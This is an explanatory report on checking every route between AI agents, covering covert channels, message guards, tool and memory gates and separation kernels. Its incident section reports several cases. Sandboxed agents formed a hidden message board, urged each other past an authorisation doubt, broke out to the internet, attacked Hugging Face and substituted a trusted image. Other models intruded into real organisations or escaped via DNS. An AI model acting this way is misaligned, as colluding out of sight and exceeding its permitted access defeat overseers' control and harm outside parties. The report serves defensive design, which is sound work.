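The 100 percent figures do not establish that the capacity is zero. Capacity is the maximum over all ways of encoding information, and these tests covered only the methods Metere chose, with 20 trials per text channel, so they cannot rule out a better encoding. Metere also works for the company behind the software. By contrast, the limit set by a fixed list of texts holds for any encoding. Even with such a list, as Metere acknowledges, an agent can always reveal one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

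When a limit would disrupt normal work, the company could use auditing instead. The ticket tool could record each status change and who made it, and the company could investigate unusual patterns. Gligor warns that an audit cannot generally determine what information leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it, and that ordinary activity can look the same as a covert channel. The record would help the company spot heavy use, but a single change that reveals a complaint would look like any other.

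### Why bother while ordinary routes are open?

An agent that can put a customer file in a shared folder does not need to encode it in ticket statuses. Gligor makes this argument about discretionary policies, which let users and the programs acting for them decide whom to share data with. Because these policies cannot prevent a malicious program from releasing data through ordinary files and messages, Gligor considers covert channels irrelevant to them. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) similarly argues that a malicious user with a high clearance does not need a covert channel to reveal secrets.

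Measurements of agents' shared memory support this argument. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents could read entries outside their permitted scope in all 164 attempts when they requested an entry by its identifier. Searches by meaning exposed such entries in 43.9 percent of 164 tests. An ordinary read returns a whole entry at once, so slowing ticket changes in that system would accomplish very little.

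The company should therefore check the folder, the memory store and the other ordinary routes first. The matrix helps here because it also finds indirect ordinary routes, such as the nightly summary. The argument for ignoring covert channels holds only while the ordinary routes remain open. The company's policy forbids customer data to reach the mail agent whatever the records agent decides, so it is not discretionary. Once the company enforces this policy on every ordinary route, an agent trying to get around it has only covert channels left, and closing the folder does not reduce their capacity.

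How much further the company should go in limiting covert channels depends on the secret and on who might leak it. Ordinary checks are the right defense against a records agent that carelessly copies a complaint into a file. Covert channels matter more if an attacker might control the agent or if the agent might evade the policy by itself. In those cases, moderate rate limits may be enough if the company only needs to protect long documents. But if it must hide whether a particular customer has complained, it can't let even one ticket status depend on the file.

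## What do published failures show about where checks were missing?

Agents in real systems have already affected each other, and outside organisations, through routes that nobody checked. Of the six failures below, all from 2025 and 2026, a perfect message guard would have stopped only one. A perfect guard inspects every message agents send each other through the system's official channels and blocks every one that breaks the policy. Four of the six cases come from OpenAI, and three of those involve the same package store, so they are not independent evidence.

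### One agent recruits another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other internal records. If one of its Now Assist agents can't finish a task, an orchestrator looks for another agent that can help. In a 2025 demonstration by the security company AppOmni, text in a support ticket led a ticket-sorting agent to bring in a more powerful agent, which copied a restricted ticket to a place where the text's author could read it.

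The feature's three requirements were met by default: the language model supported it, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and the orchestrator could find every newly published agent. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without realising it.

ServiceNow's access rules stopped the ticket's author from opening the restricted ticket directly. But the agents acted with the permissions of whoever started them, in this test an administrator, so the same rules allowed the copy. The system checked the wrong person's permissions, which breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's condition that a system must reliably identify the source of every request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* calls this a confused deputy attack, in which a party with few permissions gets a more privileged one to act for it. ServiceNow's protection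 against hidden instructions was switched on but did not prevent the attack.

A perfect message guard would have stopped this failure, provided that requests for help passed through the guard. The sorting agent could read tickets but not change them, so it had to ask the second agent to make the copy. The guard could have blocked that request because sorting a ticket gave the agent no reason to request a copy of a different one. If the sorting agent had been able to edit tickets, it could have made the copy without sending a message.

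AppOmni tested agents it had deployed itself, and MIT's AI Agent Index classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni also sells a product that monitors agents for this behaviour. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. AppOmni's Aaron Costello agreed that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow did patch a separate flaw in its agent software, and CyberScoop reported that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting it. Customers have to deal with the default settings themselves, and AppOmni advises them to require human approval for powerful tools and to put agents with different tasks in different teams.

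### A package store becomes a message board

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes. It intended most of the agents in them to work alone, and for many tasks it did not enable communication between agents. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a shared store of software packages for the agents to install.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May 2026, when an agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a file it needed for its task. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the store gradually turned into a message board.

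At this stage the agents could communicate without exploiting any security flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given them a shared credential for installing packages, which also let them write and read notes in the store. The store accepted the credential, but a shared credential can't show which agent is making a request. OpenAI's policy was that these agents should not communicate, but nothing in the store enforced it.

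A message guard on OpenAI's official collaboration tool would have had nothing to inspect, because the agents were not using that tool.

OpenAI's first repair closed the route only briefly. On 5 July, the company took the store offline after heavy use by agents caused an outage. It then removed the shared credential from new tasks, restricted the requests that agents could make, and rebuilt the store, which erased the notes. By 8 July, agents were communicating again, this time by putting their messages in directory names.

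A shared resource matrix would have listed file contents and directory names as separate attributes, and would also have needed a row for the record of recent downloads. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents with the safety organisation Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that agents could notice which packages others were fetching even before any of them deliberately sent a message. The report also noted that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

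Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of these agents were probably stuck, since 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test's 898 tasks. Agents seem more likely to look for an unchecked route when they can't complete a task by permitted means.

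Deleting the notes also could not remove what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the July activity while the first board existed, and it believes this training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. Training can therefore pass the effects of one agent's behaviour to later agents, even if the developer deletes every file in between.

OpenAI staff had seen the board well before July. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff did not notice it for weeks. By OpenAI's account, an internal team observed it around 26 May, two weeks after the first note. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to agents using the store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage did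 not recognise the board's significance. More detection would have achieved little here, because the people who received the warnings let the agents continue.

### The outer boundary fails too

The store also gave agents a way onto the internet. The sandboxes' network controls blocked direct connections, but the store had its own internet access so that it could download packages. On 9 July, the controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly. The agent then exploited flaws in the store to connect through it.

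In the earlier graph, OpenAI had a check on the arrow from the agent to the internet, but the agent could still reach the internet through the store.

The store failed Anderson's other two requirements. It was not tamperproof, because agents first gained administrator rights over it on 26 June and could then change how it worked. It was also too complex for OpenAI to have analysed completely. Over several weeks, agents found a series of flaws in it that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer had known about. The isolation of every sandbox depended on the store, although OpenAI had treated it as a convenience for installing software.

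The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for help with their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Checking the agents' messages may well have limited the damage. The agents used the board to share stolen credentials and working methods, and METR concluded that together they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. When one agent paused because it doubted that an action was authorised, another posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. A competent guard inside the package store would have blocked that post, but OpenAI would first have had to recognise the store as a channel. Even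 with that guard, a single agent could have used the store to reach the internet.

OpenAI eventually removed the store from this environment. It also moved risky tasks into more strongly isolated sandboxes and added a second, independent layer of network controls.

These agents ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could reduce the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold in the same test, so these events are poor evidence of how often a commercial agent would behave this way.

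METR's findings also have limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them long, and relied on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published version, but METR states that these removals did not affect its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise.

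### Different content under a trusted name

In the same week in July, an agent exploited another flaw to save its own software image in the store under the name of a trusted one. A software image is a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run. Any later task that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agent's version.

OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another task had used the image, so this case shows a possible harm, not an actual one. As with the Cursor flaw, the content changed but was still trusted. A guard reading a message that named the trusted image would have found nothing wrong with the name, but checking the image's fingerprint when a task ran it would have revealed the substitution.

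Old data in the store caused another failure on 19 July. Agents running a different model regained administrator rights using key material they found in a readable part of the store. Earlier agents had left it there, so none of them had to send it.

### A boundary that exists only in the instructions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

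The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Unlike OpenAI's models, these models had no boundary to break through. A sentence in a prompt can't block a connection, and this one made matters worse by leading the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

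In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it concluded that its target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had continued after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents can't establish that newer models behave better, and the research model stopped only after it had broken in.

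The models reached these systems directly, so a guard on messages between agents would have made no difference.

Occasional audits would probably have missed the problem as well. With only six such runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that kind of check does not depend on finding a rare event.

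Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review first turned up signs of internet access. It has since committed to monitoring test transcripts continuously and examining its contractors' environments more rigorously.

### An alarm without a stop

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

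Complete mediation requires a check before access. An alarm comes after access, so even if the shutdown had worked, the model could have had internet access for up to 15 minutes.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), describes a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The infrastructure that runs the models enforces the order, so stopping a model no longer depends on each research project having built its own shutdown correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that its layers of isolation still can't guarantee containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) lists communication across isolated tasks among the problems its own models found when OpenAI had them attack the new defences.

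### The cases compared

| Case | What lay outside the checks | Requirement that failed | Harm | Would a perfect message guard have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow Now Assist | A low-privileged user's influence over agents with an administrator's permissions | Identify the source of every request | Demonstration only | Yes, if requests for help passed through it |
| OpenAI message board | Files and directory names in the package store | Check every access | Agents meant to work alone shared data and plans | No, the agents did not use the official tool |
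| Attack on Hugging Face | Internet connections made by the package store | Check every access; resist tampering; be small enough to analyse | Real intrusion | No |
| Substituted software image | The content stored under a trusted name | Check again at the time of use | No known use | No |
| Anthropic's security tests | The test machines' internet connection | Check every access | Real intrusions at three organisations | No |
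| OpenAI's September escape | A gap in DNS filtering | Check every access | Limited internet access | No |

The last column can't be used to estimate how many failures message guards prevent, because when a guard blocks a harmful message, there is usually no incident to publish. The published failures are also not a representative sample. AppOmni was looking for weaknesses in a product, and Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed an attack. Both AI companies were testing hacking skills with safeguards reduced, which made intrusions more likely than in ordinary office work.

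None of the six cases involves a business team whose agents leaked customer data through an ordinary shared folder. This absence is weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because a company that checks only messages would have no reason to investigate one.

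## Do added checks on tools and memory close the gap?

A developer can keep the message guard and add a check on every other route. For the records-and-mail team, this means checks on the email and ticket tools, the shared folder, the memory store and the workflow state. These checks stop many failures that a message guard can't. They achieve complete mediation only if they cover every route and work from the same information.

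### A gate on the action

A tool gate can refuse an action even if a false message has convinced every agent. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, published in October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested a gate that required proof of approval for protected actions, such as paying an expense. The proof consisted of statements with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Ordinary code at the tool accepted a proof only if:

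- the signed statements covered this exact action, object and version
- the proof was recent enough
- the signers included a group that the policy allows to approve the action.

Each of four models faced 240 cases in which the claimed approval was false and the proof was invalid:

| Model | Requested the action | Gate carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 percent | 0 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
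| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1 percent | 0 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2 percent | 0 percent |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since the code rejects every invalid proof whatever the model does. The more important result is in the middle column, which shows that two of the models would have taken the action about half the time. The system's safety therefore came from the gate rather than the agents' judgement.

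Zhu and colleagues assume complete mediation without testing it. In their model, each connection between an agent and an action either has a proof check or lacks one. If the mail agent could also send email through an unchecked shell command, even a perfect check on the email tool would not stop those emails.

### How many signers does a false approval need?

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim. If 𝒬 is the collection of groups that may approve an action, then:

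authority cut = the size of the smallest group in 𝒬

Suppose one manager's signature can approve a disclosure. The smallest group that can approve it has one member, so the cut is 1. If two of three managers must sign, the possible groups are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and the cut is 2. If an emergency rule also let the director approve alone, the cut would return to 1, because only the smallest group counts.

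Two rules with the same cut can have different probabilities of failure. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of holding each manager's key, independently of the others. A rule that requires one named manager then fails 5 percent of the time. A rule that accepts any one of the three has the same cut but fails 14 percent of the time. The two-of-three rule fails 0.7 percent of the time.

These figures assume that nobody can forge or share keys. If the three managers' approvals all go through one service account, an attacker who controls that account can sign for all of them. The cut also assumes that honest signers don't approve false claims by mistake, and that the gate cannot check claims independently.

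Once an attacker controls enough signers to satisfy the gate, it offers no protection. In a test with Llama 4 Maverick on 80 tasks, no false claim led to an action when fewer signers than that were compromised, but every false claim did once the number was reached. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that passed the study's preliminary checks, but the gate's part in the result doesn't depend on the model, because a valid signature shows who approved a claim, not whether it is true. Requiring more signers can also discourage legitimate work. In another part of the study, Claude requested only 0.8 percent of the justified actions under a two-of-three rule.

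The gate could look up the fact instead, but then its decision depends on the source being correct. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy into tool gates that rely on structured data returned by tools. If the policy allows payments to anyone in the transaction history, an outsider who can add an entry to that history can become an approved recipient. *Agenra* (2026) has a core with machine-checked proofs, but a compromised directory could still give it a wrong address, and it can't enforce a rule that the policy leaves out.

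### Intercepting tool calls in many frameworks

Companies often use several agent frameworks, and writing a separate gate for each is laborious. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a layer that works with 14 frameworks. It modifies the software that connects a program to its language model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the layer holds the call and sends it to a gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns of dangerous content and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

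The gateway stopped all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). All six were ordinary database queries that contained an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible compared with a model's response time. But the attacks came from known categories, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants may get past the rules.

The paper's threat model excludes calls made outside the modified software, although its subtitle is "No Tool Call Left Unchecked". An agent might make one approved call to run a script that then contacts a database itself. *Kairos* notes that monitors at this layer cover only the actions an agent declares, which is one reason to put a monitor at the boundary of the whole system. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found a similar gap in coding agents, where a limit on file paths applied only within the tool that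 implemented it, so a shell command could reach the same files.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) goes further and claims complete mediation for its own tool gate, which runs as a separate process between the model and the tool server. The claim depends on the gate being the only way to reach the tools, as with Anderson's query system.

### Four checks on a memory

A single item in long-term memory can pass through several stages before it affects another agent. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, put a gate at each one:

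| Gate | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Before the store saves an item | Rejects passwords and other credentials, quarantines risky items, adds a warning to doubtful ones |
| Retrieval | Before an item enters an agent's prompt | Excludes items that are risky, inactive or outside the agent's permitted scope |
| Promotion | Before a private item becomes shared | Applies a stricter risk limit and refuses items marked as external |
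| Reuse | Before another agent receives a shared item | Checks the item's scope and whether it is still active |

The first three gates use a risk score from 0 to 1, which fixed rules calculate from eight signals. The item's origin and history together make up 44 percent of the score. The rest comes mainly from suspicious wording, such as claims that someone has already verified the item. Retrieval excludes any item that scores 0.48 or more, and promotion excludes any that scores 0.34 or more.

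For example, a private note from an outside tool can score 0.85 for its origin. This signal has a weight of 0.24, so it adds about 0.20 to the total, which isn't enough on its own to cross either limit. The separate rule about external items still keeps the note out of shared memory.

The tests used teams of eight agents, three of them under an attacker's control, and planted misleading items in memory. Xiong and colleagues compared their design with seven other guards. Six of these monitor communication between agents, and the seventh, PIGuard, screens memories as agents retrieve them. The table gives the percentage of honest agents' final answers that had drawn on a poisoned memory and failed the task, with the agents running Gemma 4 31B:

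| Benchmark | No guard | Six communication guards | PIGuard | MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (choosing actions in apps) | 68.8 | 56.4 to 73.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LongMemEval (long user histories) | 67.8 | 64.3 to 90.1 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 75.1 | 74.2 to 87.7 | 55.6 | 5.8 |
| InjectAgent (using tools) | 84.4 | 71.8 to 84.3 | 32.3 | 56.1 |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 28.7 | 23.3 to 29.4 | 22.5 | 21.8 |

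The communication guards made little difference here, and some made matters worse. This is the clearest measurement so far of what happens when harm comes through a route the guard doesn't cover. But with Qwen3.5-122B on MMLU, all six guards cut the rate from 51.4 percent to 11 percent or less, perhaps because the poisoned content also appeared in messages.

PIGuard did better than MAPLE-Guard on InjectAgent. On LongMemEval, 55.4 percent of tasks succeeded with PIGuard, 42.3 percent with MAPLE-Guard, and 69.6 percent with the two combined.

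In a controlled comparison on AppWorld, the four gates together also did much better than a retrieval gate alone, with 88.4 percent of tasks succeeding compared with 65.0 percent. But in both cases the guard received feedback after each task on whether the answer was correct, and used it to adjust its trust in the memories involved. Without that feedback, the success rate with all four gates fell to 67.7 percent, and the share of harmed answers rose from 0.1 to 16.3 percent. Companies seldom have an answer key for their daily work, so 67.7 percent is a better guide to what they could expect.

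The records-and-mail team has a different problem from the one in these tests. MAPLE-Guard looks for memories that would mislead an agent. An accurate complaint summary from a trustworthy records agent would not do that, so it would get a low risk score and could pass all four gates on its way to the mail agent. The gates are in the right places for the company's policy, but they would have to apply a different rule, such as keeping every note derived from a customer file private to the records agent. They would also have to identify those notes, and the design assumes that the metadata recording each item's origin is reliable.

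### A combined guard, followed through one leak

MAS-Guard, the Oracle design that checks messages, tool calls and tool results, prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with little loss in performance on harmless tasks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, the average score on those tasks fell from 50.0 to 48.4 percent.

Inside each agent, Kachuee and colleagues use three language-model checks. One looks for malicious instructions from the user, another looks for instructions hidden in tool results, and the third asks whether a tool call serves the user's task. In the records-and-mail team, the leak through the shared folder would go through them as follows:

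1. The records agent saves a complaint summary in the folder. The tool-call check passes this because saving the summary is part of the task. The check does not assess whether the folder is a suitable destination.
2. The mail agent opens the folder to fetch an attachment. If the developer has marked the file-reading tool as read-only, the tool-call check doesn't run.
3. The summary arrives as a tool result. The check on results looks for hidden instructions, finds none and passes it.

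Every required check ran and returned the correct result for what it tested, but none tested whether the company's policy was followed. The company could add such a check by writing a contract for the folder tool that lists what it may receive and return. MAS-Guard supports these contracts, and its test on AgentLeak used them for tools.

In that test, MAS-Guard cut the share of attacks that leaked data from 24.9 to 3.8 percent with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 42.8 to 17.0 percent with Grok 4.3. The contracts were unusually precise because a program wrote one for each case from the benchmark's own lists of permitted and forbidden fields. A company would have to draw up those lists itself.

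The test also left out three of AgentLeak's seven channels (shared memory, logs and artifacts), so a run counted as safe if private data leaked only through those. Data from a blocked message can still be in memory, so the true leakage rates could be higher than measured.

### Messages that carry evidence

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes attaching independent evidence to claims such as "a manager approved this disclosure". A trusted service called the signer records agents' tool calls and human approvals in a log that the agents can't edit. When an agent makes a claim, its message includes the relevant log entries and the signer's signature. The receiving agent's software checks them in about a millisecond and marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. It never marks a claim as proven if the claim rests only on the sender's own report.

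Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a lie. A receiver using the protocol accepted 10 of the lies, or 1.4 percent. A receiver using plain Agent2Agent messages accepted all 712, and receivers using modeled versions of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Most of those protocols establish who sent a message, which does little to help a receiver detect a lie from that sender.

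The 10 accepted lies all used out-of-date evidence. In five, software tests had passed, someone changed the code, the tests then failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. The log entry was real, but it didn't show that the tests still passed. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence.

An approval also has to match the request. An early version of the protocol left that comparison to the receiver, so a receiver that relied only on the protocol's verdict accepted a $5 approval for a $50 request. The current version can check whether an approval covers the action.

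All of this depends on the signer, because an attacker who controls it can produce evidence for anything. The protocol also depends on trusted programs to run tools and report the results. It covers only claims in messages, so the mail agent could use it to verify a manager's approval, but it would have no effect on what the agent reads in the shared folder.

### When do separate checks add up?

Added checks on tools and memory can close the gap in principle, because the path test for complete mediation doesn't require a single guard to do all the checking. Whether a real system passes depends on its inventory of paths, how it handles new tools, and whether the checks share one policy and one record of where data came from.

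Inventories are easy to get wrong, even for someone who sets out to be thorough. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, built an experimental operating system whose core checks agents' tool calls. The first version of the paper claimed that the system mediated 100 percent of 123 paths. Son later rebuilt the test, listed 59 paths and withdrew the claim:

| Paths from agents to the system | Number |
|---|---|
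| Checked | 43 |
| No check needed, because they only read descriptive data or reach no protected resource | 10 |
| Reach a resource without a check | 6 |

The six unchecked paths store and fetch data and send and receive messages, which are ways one agent can affect another. Son plans to add gates to them. Even the new list covers only direct calls from agents to the system and leaves out memory regions that agents share. Publishing the list is still very useful because others can look for what it omits, which they can't do with a percentage.

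An inventory also goes out of date, for example when a developer adds a shared object. If the system refuses access to anything without a gate, the new object can't be used until someone adds one, so the developer will soon notice. If the system allows access by default, the object works without a gate and the gap may go unnoticed.

Current designs don't consistently refuse by default. MAS-Guard can block any route that isn't on its list, but Kachuee and colleagues let unlisted routes through in one benchmark because its frameworks create routes that nobody could list in advance. Their design lets a guard inspect the registration of a new tool, but the version they tested has no local check for it. If the guard's checks take too long, it lets the event through, which keeps the agents working but means an overloaded guard can let events through before it finishes checking them.

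Separate checks can enforce different versions of the policy. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a case in which three teams each maintain a gate and a changed limit reaches only two of the gates. It proposes generating all the gates from one policy file. The gates may also need to share counts. Suppose the company allows at most 10 customer addresses to leave the system each day through the email and ticket tools combined. If each tool's gate keeps its own count, 20 addresses can leave without either gate recording a violation. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by sending selected tool calls through a common boundary that holds shared policy state.

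Some gates can safely stay independent. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) uses the term "policy domain" for calls governed by one policy, one log of authorisations and one procedure for changing the rules. Two domains can work separately if they share no actions, logs or policies. The company could therefore run its meeting-room bookings under a separate gate. It couldn't put the folder and the email tool under separate gates, because the policy on customer data applies to both.

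A shared policy still isn't enough if the gates have no record of where data came from. When the mail agent attaches a file, the email gate may confirm that the recipient is a real customer and that the agent is allowed to send attachments, but these checks don't show that the file summarises someone else's complaint. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps one record of each piece of data's origin for all agents, outside their control. If a contacts tool returns a phone number, the system can recognise the number later in an email, even if a different agent sends it. The record covers only data that passes through points the system observes, so it depends on the same inventory as the gates. Matching values also works better for phone numbers than for a complaint that an agent has reworded. Labels that stay with data as it changes are meant to handle that case.

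Connections between systems need their own checks. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) modeled combinations of several agent protocols and found counterexamples to 30 of 43 security requirements at the boundaries between them. A protocol could pass all its own checks and still fail once another protocol trusted its output. The component that joins two protocols often makes the most important security decisions, but usually neither protocol's rules cover it.

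### Violations that no single run contains

Even a complete set of gates with a shared policy and record can miss one kind of violation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. It may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday if the user's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, but Wednesday if it is a confidential job interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own, because the user is free on both days. The violation is in the difference between the offers, because the choice of day depends on why the user is busy on Monday.

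Pandey, Jain and colleagues proved that **a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind.** Each run complies with the rule when considered alone, so flagging it would be a false alarm, and the monitor has to pass every run. This is true however capable the monitor is, and it also applies to a set of gates if they all examine only the current run.

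In an experiment, nine language models acting as judges approved the individual actions in such a case almost every time, but flagged the violation when they received both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems that the paper surveys compares runs. Because a model's choices are partly random, two runs may produce different offers by chance, so a monitor would need many runs to establish that the reason for an appointment affects the offer.

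The best monitor of single runs can cover seven of the paper's eight classes of violation, although for one of the seven it also stops some harmless actions. One class consists of disclosures that are each permitted but together exceed what the user agreed to. A live agent made this mistake in 22 of 60 runs, and a guard that tracked the combined disclosures prevented all of them.

For the remaining class, a monitor that checks one run at a time can be safe only if it also raises false alarms. For instance, it could block everything the assistant sends after reading the reason for an appointment. A simpler solution is to give the assistant a calendar that shows only "free" or "busy", so that its choices can't depend on the reasons.

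## Can isolation leave the checked channels as the only ones?

Checks on tools and memory protect a system only if the developer finds every route that needs one. The best argument for message guards is that a developer can also remove routes until agents can affect each other only through messages. Deleting the message arrows in the team's graph would then leave no path, so a message guard would achieve complete mediation by construction, though it could still misjudge a message.

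The argument is sound if the agents really share nothing else. Computer scientists have worked on that condition since the early 1980s.

### Separation kernels

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) discusses the ACCAT Guard, an early message guard that passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system passed freely, and a human officer reviewed every message in the other direction. The guard ran on an operating-system kernel that allowed information to flow only towards the more classified side, so the reviewed messages had to go through special programs permitted to break that rule. Verifying those programs took far more resources than planned.

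Rushby proposed that the kernel should only keep programs apart, and that the components that pass information between them should enforce the policy. A separation kernel makes programs on one shared computer behave as if each ran on its own computer, with a few wires between the computers.

One of Rushby's examples is a device that encrypts data on its way to a network. One large program handles the readable data and another handles the network. The data passes between them through encryption hardware, but the packet headers contain delivery information that must stay readable, so they take a separate bypass. A small program called a censor checks that whatever uses the bypass looks like a header. Nobody has to verify the two large programs, because they can reach each other only through the encryption hardware or the censor.

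The censor is a kind of message guard that checks headers, which is much easier than judging free text because headers have a rigid format. Even so, Rushby expected it only to reduce illicit communication to an acceptable level.

To show that the permitted channels are the only ones, Rushby proposed cutting them. Suppose programs A and B communicate through a shared object X. Replace it with two private objects, X₁ for A and X₂ for B. If A and B can no longer affect each other at all, X was their only channel. This helps because complete isolation is easier to prove than isolation with exceptions. The main condition is that when an action by A takes the system from state s to state s′, B's view stays the same:

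view of B in s = view of B in s′

Further conditions cover input and output devices and require that A gets the same results as it would on a computer of its own.

Rushby described a working separation kernel that occupied only about 5,000 words of memory. It could be this small because its designers restricted the hardware and the programs:

- The number of programs was fixed, and each had a permanent area of memory.
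- Each device belonged to one program.
- No device could use direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the memory protection.
- Each program ran until it gave up the processor voluntarily. If one refused, the designers considered this a reliability problem and not a security problem.

Few agent platforms could operate under these restrictions. The platforms start and stop agents on demand, and their disks and network cards normally use direct memory access. The last restriction also leaves a possible timing channel, since a program with a clock could measure how long another program used the processor.

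Shared services need separate treatment. Rushby and Randell, in *A Distributed Secure System* (1983), designed a network in which each ordinary computer handled only one security level and reached the others through a small trusted device. They did not trust the ordinary computers, but they had to trust a file store that served several levels to enforce the policy itself. They also listed four ways to keep activities apart: separate hardware, separate times with a reset in between, a separation kernel, and encryption.

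### The MILS architecture

MILS, originally short for "Multiple Independent Levels of Security", turned these ideas into a general design method. *Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008) divides the work into two levels. At the policy level, designers split the system into components and decide which channels to allow, as if every component had its own computer. At the resource-sharing level, they decide which components share hardware. The components must not be able to detect the sharing. *Component Security Integration* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues) warns that flaws at the second level might add communication paths missing from the design.

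Rushby says that a channel must give the receiver access to only one place, called a port, and not to the sender's whole memory. Otherwise, the network program in the encryption device could read data that the censor had received but not yet checked. A message guard has the same weakness if agents can read its queue or its log of blocked messages.

Second, a one-way channel often needs a signal in the other direction. Say the mail agent forwards customers' replies to the records agent for filing, which the company's policy allows. If the records agent falls behind, it has to tell the mail agent to wait. That signal travels in the direction the policy restricts, and it can reveal something about the records agent's work. The company can avoid the signal by accepting that some messages will be lost or by making both agents work to a fixed timetable.

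### Isolating the records-and-mail team

An isolated version of the team gives each agent its own sandbox and replaces everything the agents used to share:

| Object | Isolated version |
|---|---|
| Messages | The guard is the only connection between the sandboxes. |
| Customer files | Only the records agent's sandbox contains them. |
| Shared folder | Each agent has a private folder and sends files to others as attachments. |
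| Long-term memory | Each agent has a private store. |
| Workflow state | Fixed code tracks the steps and sends each agent a message when its turn comes. |
| Ticket tool | Each agent reaches it through a monitor and has its own allowance of calls. |
| Email tool | Only the mail agent can reach it, through the monitor. |

Agents send content by value: each message contains the whole text rather than an identifier for text stored elsewhere. The guard then inspects exactly what the recipient will read, which solves the problem in Microsoft's word-counting example.

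The ticket tool is still a shared object, so the monitor has to check both what each agent writes to a ticket and what it reads from one. Even here, checking only the messages between agents would not be enough, and the guard would also have to handle tool calls.

The company can test the design with Rushby's cutting method. It disconnects the message channel, gives each agent a private copy of the tickets, and checks whether one agent can still affect another. The original team would fail this test because its agents share a limit on ticket calls, so the isolated version gives each agent a separate allowance.

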